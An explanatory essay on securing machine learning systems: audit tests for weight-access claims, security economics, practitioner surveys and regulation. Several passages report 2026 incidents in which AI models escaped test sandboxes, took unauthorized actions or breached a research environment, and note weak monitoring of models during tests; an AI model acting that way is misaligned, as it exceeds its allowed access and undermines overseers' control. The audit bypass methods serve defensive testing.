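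SB 53 similarly strengthens the weakest grade of evidence. A large developer that ignores its published framework, or makes materially false statements about following it, risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the law requires developers to describe their security practices without setting a minimum standard, so a developer can comply by promising little and doing what it promised. The reporting duty is also narrow. Theft of weights is a reportable incident in its own right only if it leads to death or injury, whereas companies that sign the EU code commit to reporting serious breaches, including theft of weights, within five days.

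The company with the bank's letters is too small for the frontier laws to apply. It could fall under the Cyber Resilience Act if it sells a program that customers install in the EU, but probably not if it only offers a website. Privacy law and the company's contract with the bank are likely to matter more.

### Checking one claim

If a developer claims that "access to weights needs two people's approval," an auditor first has to settle what this covers. "Weights" could mean only the finished model, or also backups, compressed versions and the copies saved during training. "Access" could mean copying the file or just asking the model a question. An inference server also reads the weights every time it starts, and nobody approves each start. An auditor can test a more specific claim, such as that no person can read a usable copy of the weights, and no program can load one, unless two different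 people have approved the person's request or the program.

| Evidence | What the auditor does | What would disprove the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Exports the permissions for every place that holds a copy | One account can read a copy, or switch off the rule, by itself |
| Logs | Matches every read of a weight file to two earlier approvals, or to an approved program | A read with no match |
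| Emergency accounts | Lists them and has staff open one under supervision | One person can use the account to reach the weights |
| Attempted bypass | Gives testers one employee's account and asks them to copy a protected decoy file | The testers get the file |

The auditor should take the configuration settings directly from the systems, because the company could choose which screenshots to provide. The accounts most likely to break the rule belong to backup software, the owner of the cloud account and administrators who can edit the rule. The owner's token stolen from LiteLLM in October gave this kind of control.

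Auditors need logs because settings that are correct today don't show what happened last month. Suppose people and programs read weight files 2,000 times in a quarter, and 20 of those reads lacked proper approval. An auditor who checks 25 reads at random has a 22% chance of finding at least one of the 20, and would need to check about 280 for a 95% chance. A program can compare all 2,000 reads with the approval records, so the auditor has little reason to sample.

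The comparison works only if the two records come from different systems. If the approval tool writes both, someone who bypasses the tool leaves no trace in either, so the list of reads should come from the storage system. The auditor can also look at how long approvers took. If one of them approved 200 requests within three seconds each, probably only the other approver reviewed those requests, even though each has two approvals on record.

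Many companies have emergency accounts that let one engineer access everything during a failure at night. A claim that two people must approve all access is then false, even if nobody has ever misused these accounts. The developer can require a second person in emergencies too, though this may prolong an outage. Or it can narrow the claim to say that two people must approve access except through three named emergency accounts, and that any use of these alerts the security team within five minutes. The auditor can test the narrower claim by having someone use one of the accounts outside working hours and timing the alert.

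Testers can try to bypass the protections on model weights by targeting a decoy file, so that they never handle real weights. The decoy should sit in the same storage as the real weights, under the same rules. The testers can try to approve their own request from a second account, restore a backup to an unprotected folder, or submit a training job that copies the file somewhere else. They should then repeat these attempts with an administrator's account, and also try to get from one approver's account to the other's, as in the LiteLLM attack.

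If the claim passes all four checks, an outsider has good reason to believe it for the systems and dates the auditor covered. Passing gives no assurance against two employees working together. The developer can keep the evidence current by running the log comparison every day and repeating the bypass test after any major change to storage or permissions.

### Paperwork

Auditors may check a developer's paperwork without testing its security. The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, who would like to be hired again, and reading an access policy takes less work than testing whether it is enforced. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their main business. Ten described having to put blind faith in other companies' compliance. Two, both working in IT infrastructure or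 security, reported financial pressure on auditors to sign off. The researchers recruited from their own professional contacts, so these numbers don't show how common the pressure is, but the conflict of interest exists wherever the audited company pays.

Two interviewees wanted certificates backed by measurements, and three thought that ISO standards, which are often used for certification, were no longer enough and wanted technical assessments in real time. The log comparison is an example of both, and a developer can't pass it by writing a better policy. The contract can also let the auditor choose which systems and records to examine, and set a fee that doesn't depend on the result. A bank with enough bargaining power could choose the auditor itself.

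Some paperwork is worth having, since an auditor can't check the permissions on a copy of the weights that nobody has listed. A 30-person company can't afford a long penetration test every year, but it could export its permissions and compare its logs itself, then pay for a few days of testing on the storage that holds the letters. That would give the bank better evidence than a long set of written policies.

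### Disclosure

Developers have good reason to keep some security details private, because publishing them can help attackers. Attackers could start with a program they know is unpatched, or bribe someone on a list of emergency account holders. If a developer reveals that its alarm goes off when outgoing traffic rises by 10%, a thief can copy the weights slowly enough to avoid triggering it.

Other facts are much less useful to an attacker. A thief who learns that two people must approve access still needs both approvals. Once a flaw is repaired, a developer can also describe it, as OpenAI's outside researchers did, so that other companies can look for the same mistake. Urgent warnings can go through a private channel. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study ranked trusted systems for sharing incidents and threat information second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

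Secrecy also protects developers whose security is poor, so someone outside the company needs to see the details even if the public doesn't. An auditor can examine everything and publish a page stating the exact claim, the dates, the systems left out, who paid for the audit, and how many serious problems remain open. Under SB 53, a developer may similarly remove details from its published framework for security reasons, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

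## Why security work is put off, and what gets it done

Most of the basic controls for a machine learning system are old, cheap and well documented. Engineers have known for years that they should revoke exposed keys, pin their software packages and delete spare copies of sensitive files. Many put the work off anyway, including some who understand the danger.

Security work is put off in ordinary software too. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, blamed bad incentives at least as much as bad technology. Anderson and Moore reviewed later research in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). They argued that companies gain from being first to market, buyers can't tell secure products from insecure ones, and the people who could prevent harm often don't suffer it.

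### The race to be first

A product has a network effect if each new user makes it more valuable to the others, as with telephones. Anderson points out that information products are also often expensive to develop, almost free to copy, and costly for customers to switch away from. Markets with these features tend to end up with one dominant company, so an early product can beat a better one.

A company that builds a platform has to attract other developers, and strict security makes their work harder. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, so the controls often made no difference. According to Anderson and Moore, platform vendors commonly neglect security while they are winning a market, then add too much to lock customers in.

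Anderson sums up the attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and considers it perfectly rational in many of these markets. A hypothetical example shows why. Two firms are competing to sell letter assistants to banks, and the winner will earn $100 million. Each can launch now or first spend three months and $2 million on security. If they launch at the same time, each has a 50% chance of winning, but if one launches first, its chance rises to 60%. A firm that launches now has a 30% risk of a breach that would cost it $20 million, and if it wins, it must also spend $6 million on security afterwards. The table shows expected profits in millions of dollars.

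| | Rival launches early | Rival does security first |
|---|---|---|
| Firm launches early | 41 each | Firm 50.4, rival 38 |
| Firm does security first | Firm 38, rival 50.4 | 48 each |

Each firm earns more by launching early, whatever its rival does, so both launch early and each makes $7 million less than if both had waited. Promising each other to wait wouldn't solve this, because each would gain by breaking the promise. But if a breach cost a firm more than $30 million instead of $20 million, each would do better to wait, even if the other launched early.

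Large models have high fixed costs and low marginal costs, since training one can cost tens of millions of dollars and an answer costs a fraction of a cent. Makers of machine learning tools also face pressure to please developers. Ray's open job interface and PyTorch's use of pickle files, for example, both made researchers' work easier.

Network effects are weaker for the models themselves. A bank's letter assistant doesn't get much better when other banks use it, and a gateway such as LiteLLM makes it easier to switch between providers. Developers of large models still race to release them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

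### Buyers who can't judge security

The economist George Akerlof imagined a town with 50 good used cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones, called lemons, worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which cars are good, but buyers don't. A buyer might offer the average of $1,500, but nobody with a good car would accept it, so only lemons remain for sale and the price falls to about $1,000.

Anderson and Moore think that software buyers have no reason to trust a vendor's claims about security, so they won't pay more for it, and the vendor has little reason to invest in it. Often the vendor doesn't know how secure its product is either. This is especially true of a model, because its developer can't check for a backdoor by reading the weights.

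The problem also passes along the supply chain. One professional interviewed by McCormack and colleagues said companies couldn't assure clients that their AI systems were secure because they couldn't be sure of their own suppliers.

The market for lemons is a poor explanation for a developer's weak protection of its own secret weights, because the developer benefits directly from that protection and doesn't have to persuade a customer to pay for it. A lack of information could still play a part if managers can't tell whether their security works.

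### Harm to somebody else

Banks provided some of the first evidence that liability affects security. When an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong or give a refund. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. British banks spent more on security than American ones and still suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore argue that British bank staff became careless because they knew nobody would take complaints seriously.

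The countries' banks may have differed in other ways, so liability may not explain the whole gap. But the comparison suggests that liability can affect how well a company spends its security budget, as well as how much it spends.

People are also reluctant to pay for other people's safety. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that someone might happily spend $100 on software to protect his own computer, but not $1 to stop criminals from using that computer to attack Amazon.

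Both examples apply to much of machine learning. A bank chooses the letter assistant, but a leak exposes customers who had no say in it. A developer saves time by testing its models in a weak sandbox, but if a model escapes, another company may have to clean up, as Hugging Face did in July 2026.

Stolen weights are different because the theft also hurts their owner. A rival could offer the same service without paying for the training. The owner also can't repair the damage in version 3, because a new release doesn't delete the thief's copy. In the race between the two firms, the loss could easily exceed $30 million, the point at which doing security first becomes worthwhile.

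Developers therefore have a better reason to protect weights than to protect customers' letters, but that reason may still be too weak. After a theft, the owner still has its copy and can keep selling access. A state that steals a model for its intelligence service may never compete with the owner, and the owner may never learn of the theft. Better models can also reduce the stolen model's commercial value within months, but a criminal can still use it to hurt people, and much of that harm would fall on the public.

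### What practitioners told researchers

Most interviews and surveys on this subject are from before 2025. They help explain how putting off security work became a habit, but can't show how common the habit is now.

For *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. They found that almost nine in ten organisations lacked suitable tools to secure their machine learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28, but its detailed results give 22 out of 25, leaving out three government bodies that didn't answer the question satisfactorily.

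Only six organisations were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that the big companies behind popular frameworks had already tested them against attacks. The sample excluded start-ups, and 22 of the organisations worked in fields such as finance and cybersecurity, where people presumably think about security more than most.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners anonymously for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. Twenty-four said someone had got around one of their AI systems, but only five described an attack that exploited machine learning itself. Two of those five involved autonomous vehicles and may have been accidents. In another case, employees who labelled training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared automation would replace them.

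Grosse and colleagues found in a survey that organisations tended to have more protective measures if they had already experienced security incidents, expected an attack, or had used machine learning in production for longer. They found no such link with company size. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it can't prove that incidents led companies to act. Companies with better monitoring may also notice more incidents.

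In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at the reasons for inaction. They interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers, recruited through the freelancing site Upwork without any mention of security. Only one had ever put a defence against attacks on models in place, and nearly half had not heard of the subject.

The participants had little incentive to learn about attacks on models. They studied what their projects, degrees and compliance courses required, which rarely included such attacks. Several worked to deadlines that left no time for defences. One participant at a bank expected any loss of accuracy to be unacceptable because it would cost money.

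Participants also struggled to assess the risk. One offered colleagues a treat if they could break his model, but such tests checked for odd inputs rather than deliberate attacks. Another thought an attacker could manipulate inputs only after getting deep into the company's systems, although outsiders could already send requests to its models. None of the 21 participants monitored a model for attacks.

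Participants also differed on who was responsible, naming the security team, the web developers or the company's owner. A small group of freelancers can't show how common these problems are across the industry, but their accounts explain how a known risk can go unaddressed without anyone deciding to accept it.

The newest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference back in 2023. Five had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects. Security education was associated with more concern about attacks, while machine learning education was not. Some of the published percentages, such as 68%, don't match any whole number of people out of 12. A separate study of 15 students tested hacking exercises as a teaching method.

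Companies now have many of the tools that practitioners lacked in 2020, including public catalogues of attacks and programs that probe models automatically. They have also connected models to customers' messages and web pages, which lets more outsiders reach the models. In 2022, 14 of the respondents who dismissed poisoning said it was because outsiders had no access to the training data, which fewer companies can safely assume today.

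The older interviews also show how hard it was to predict how attackers would get in. When Kumar and colleagues asked which attack would hurt most, none of the organisations chose software dependencies or the machine learning supply chain. Attackers used both in 2026. But one security analyst worried more about phishing and malware than about "futuristic" attacks on models, and was partly right, because stolen credentials and ordinary software flaws played a large part in the 2026 intrusions.

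### Warnings at OpenAI

Lack of knowledge is a less convincing explanation at a frontier developer, where specialists can explain the danger. In November 2026, Reuters reported that some OpenAI employees had raised security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. The report, carried by The Indian Express, relies on five unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said employees took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and that some came away believing management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

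One complaint about OpenAI was that anyone with access to its code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work. Three Reuters sources said that in 2023 the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo called "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He shared it with some board members after an outsider broke into the company and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack channels open to the whole company.

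Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. The company has also restricted access to sensitive work.

In *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026) report seeing messages in which two employees warned executives, months before the July escape, that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

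These accounts are evidence that release dates took priority over security in particular decisions, but they don't show how often this happened. Employees whose warnings led to improvements have less reason to talk to reporters, and some people may have spoken to both news organisations.

In August, after the July incident, OpenAI executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. On 2 November, OpenAI announced another security sprint, in which researchers from Cathedral Systems would use OpenAI's models to test OpenAI's defences. Reuters had already asked for comment and published its report the next day, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). The timing doesn't show that the request prompted the announcement.

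Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic disclosed this in August, but Fortune (2026) reports that the moves started in April. The company only began reviewing its test records in July, so discovering the escapes can't have been the original reason for the moves. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes the engineers as seconded, which suggests that some may return to product work.

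Nobody can compare the two efforts from these figures, because Reuters doesn't say how many production engineers OpenAI has. The British banks also show that more spending doesn't guarantee better security. It would be more useful to know which weaknesses the engineers fixed, and whether the companies keep enough engineers on the work after public attention fades.

### When waiting makes sense

Firms have good reasons to defer some security work. Many early products fail, and a firm that abandons a prototype after a month gains nothing from designing its permissions for 10,000 customers. If a control costs $100,000 now or $300,000 later, and the product has a 20% chance of surviving, waiting reduces the expected cost from $100,000 to $60,000. The saving is real as long as little can go wrong in the meantime.

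Some published attacks are also rare in practice. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) suggests that practitioners may have worried little about attacks on their models because outsiders had little access to those models. A team whose model runs only on its own verified data can reasonably fix weak passwords before defending against manipulated inputs. Mink and colleagues add that many published defences failed once attackers adapted to them, so an early buyer may pay for something that soon stops working.

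OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture to attract staff and encourage new ideas, and strictly compartmentalizing information would make that harder.

These arguments are strongest when a failure is small and reversible. A team can add a better login page next month, but it can't create a log of last month's intrusion, retrieve a customer's letters from a thief, or reconstruct which data went into a model if nobody recorded it. For a prototype, invented letters may be better than either building full protection or risking real ones.

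### The cost of fixing it later

Security gets harder to add once other people build on an insecure design. Many Windows programs needed administrator privileges, so Microsoft couldn't remove those privileges without breaking the programs. Machine learning libraries face a similar problem with old pickle files.

Finding flaws one at a time after release is also hard. Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender with 10 million hours finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total, and so has probably missed the attacker's bug. Anderson gives 100,000 and 10%, which doesn't follow from his assumptions, but the corrected figures strengthen his argument.

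OpenAI thinks that wider access to capable AI could favour defenders by making flaws faster to find and fix, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). In Anderson's example, defenders would need a very large improvement in testing to gain the advantage. If both sides could do 100 times as much testing, the attacker would find about 100 bugs, and the defender would still miss about 37 of them. With 1,000 times as much, the attacker would have less than a 5% chance of finding any bug the defender had missed. This assumes that the defender fixes every bug immediately and adds no new ones.

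Anderson suggests removing a whole class of bugs at once or keeping the security-critical part of a system small enough to check. Safetensors is an example of the first approach, because it eliminates attacks that use code hidden in weight files. A small program that controls access to the weights is an example of the second. Both are design choices, which is a reason to make them before thousands of users depend on a different design.

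A company can improve its security late, as Microsoft did. In July 2001, the Code Red worm exploited a single faulty line in Microsoft's server software. In January 2002, the company stopped developing new software for two months, paired security experts with its developers and set out to fix every known security bug. This work led to a permanent process for secure development.

Kumar and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, write that reported vulnerabilities later fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of Microsoft's database software. The comparisons involve different products, and the number of reports depends partly on how hard people look. The declines suggest that the new process helped, but they can't show how much cheaper it would have been to start earlier.

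Microsoft could also stop for two months because it already dominated its market. A small firm might run out of money during a similar pause. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays when it rebuilt its test environments in 2026.

### What could change the incentives

The remedies work in different ways, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Remedy | How it helps | Evidence | Main weakness |
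|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tools | Make the secure choice easier | Practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study wanted built-in defences | Everyone benefits, so few want to pay |
| Contract terms | Make a sale depend on security | Some of the same practitioners took courses because clients required them | Clients ask only for what they know about |
| Insurance | Charges careless firms more | Cyber-insurers came to require specific controls | Insurers can't easily tell which controls work |
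| Disclosure | Lets buyers and researchers apply pressure | Vendors fixed published flaws faster | Attackers can read the same information |
| Liability | Makes firms pay for harm to others | American banks suffered less fraud | Harm may be untraceable or too large to pay for |
| Regulation | Makes competitors accept the same delay | Mostly economic models so far | Rules can be too weak, too strict or badly enforced |

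Shared tools help even teams that have no interest in security. Several participants in Mink and colleagues' study said they would look for defences in the libraries and cloud services they already used. When PyTorch made its restricted loader the default, its users got some protection without having to study pickle files.

Tools spread more easily if they benefit the first company that adopts them. Anderson and Moore give the example of SSH, a program for logging in to remote machines securely, which a company could use internally before anyone else had it. Signed models are harder to introduce because a publisher gains little until users check the signatures. A large model hub could help by checking signatures automatically.

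A company also needs someone to use the tools. It can make one person in each machine learning team responsible for security and set aside time for that work in the project plan. This addresses the confusion about responsibility that Mink and colleagues found, and costs less than hiring a team of specialists.

**Contract terms.** A customer can write security requirements into its contract. The bank could require the letter company to report an intrusion within a day, allow an outside test and pay some of the cost of a leak. The company then has a reason to do the security work before it signs.

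General interest from customers is less effective. McCormack and colleagues heard in interviews about growing interest in security that hadn't led to any change in the systems. Customers need to ask for particular things, and Mink and colleagues' participants thought their clients knew too little about attacks on models to do so. A small customer of a frontier developer may also have to accept the standard contract or go elsewhere.

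**Insurance.** An insurer can lower the premium for a company that uses multifactor login or keeps tested backups. In 2006, Anderson and Moore found the market for cyber-insurance underdeveloped, partly because one attack can hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the breaches are independent, it will pay about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and rarely more than 20. If the breaches all come through one shared gateway, which attackers have a 1% chance of compromising each year, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one.

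The market has since developed, and insurers have begun to require specific controls. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that insurers have struggled to identify which controls reduce risk most, even with increasingly detailed questionnaires. Machine learning makes this harder because insurers have few past incidents to study and many firms depend on the same few suppliers. Insurers can therefore encourage well-tested basic controls sooner than they can judge defences against backdoors.

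**Disclosure.** Anderson and Moore cite a study that found software vendors fixed flaws faster when researchers made them public. Attacks increased, but the number of reported vulnerabilities declined over time. The result somewhat supports publishing a flaw after the vendor has had a chance to fix it, but it is less useful for dealing with a backdoor in a model that thousands of people have already copied.

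Information can also help buyers avoid bad products. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to rely on AI systems of uncertain quality. Partial disclosure helped them avoid bad systems and markedly improved the results. Even with full disclosure, they used good systems less than they should have. The experiment was about performance, which people can learn about through use, but a customer may use an insecure product for years without noticing anything wrong.

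A reward for finding flaws can also help show how secure a system is. If a developer offers $100,000 for a working attack and nobody claims it, finding one may be expensive. But criminals or states may pay more, and someone who finds a flaw can sell it to them secretly.

**Liability** is the most direct answer when harm falls on outsiders. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a model in which companies check AI agents too little whenever they bear less than the full cost of a failure. Partial liability can still change whether a company does the work at all. In the race between the two firms, suppose a breach would also cost customers $60 million. If the firm had to pay just over a sixth of that, its total loss would exceed $30 million and it would do the security work first.

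To hold a company liable, courts would have to establish whose mistake caused the harm, which is difficult when data passes through several suppliers. A 30-person company can't pay for a loss many times larger than its assets, so the threat of a bigger judgment may have little effect on it. Frontier developers have more money, but a catastrophic misuse of stolen weights could cause more damage than even they could pay for. Liability is therefore better suited to leaks of customer data than to the worst thefts.

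**Regulation.** A rule can solve the problem of the race by making both firms do security first. Each would then earn $48 million instead of $41 million, so a company might sincerely support a rule requiring security work it wouldn't do alone. The rule has to apply to all serious competitors, and someone has to check that they comply.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines a supply chain in which one developer sells a model to several competing firms. The developer first decides how much to invest in the model's safety, then negotiates fees with the firms, which can add their own safety measures. The paper deals with routine errors such as toxic answers or bad advice, not theft or catastrophic harm, but a model provider's security spending can involve similar incentives.

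Competition generally makes the firms invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The developer may invest too little, because its work benefits every customer but its fees recover only part of that benefit. With subscription fees, equal bargaining power and one plausible assumption about how well its work transfers to customers, the developer invests only about a quarter of what would be best for the industry, as long as the firms still do some safety work themselves.

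In the same range, when the developer does more work, its customers do less, and overall safety stays the same until the customers do none. Subsidizing the customers' work raises safety up to that point, after which subsidizing the developer works better. The equivalent in security could be a provider that improves its monitoring while its customers stop watching their own keys.

In Tsoy's model, minimum standards never reduce total investment, and sufficiently demanding ones raise it. Fines for accidents also raise investment. Both reduce profits, and very strict standards could make firms abandon the AI model or drive its developer out of the market. Subsidies avoid these losses but need public money. Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. This is optimistic for security, because an inspector may not know whether anyone has copied the weights.

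A regulator could start with rules that are easy to check and that prevent irreversible losses. These could require a frontier developer to keep a complete list of the copies of its weights, keep logs that an intruder can't delete, and run tests in isolated environments. The letter company could start with its contract with the bank, because the bank can refuse to send any letters until the company has shown who can read them.
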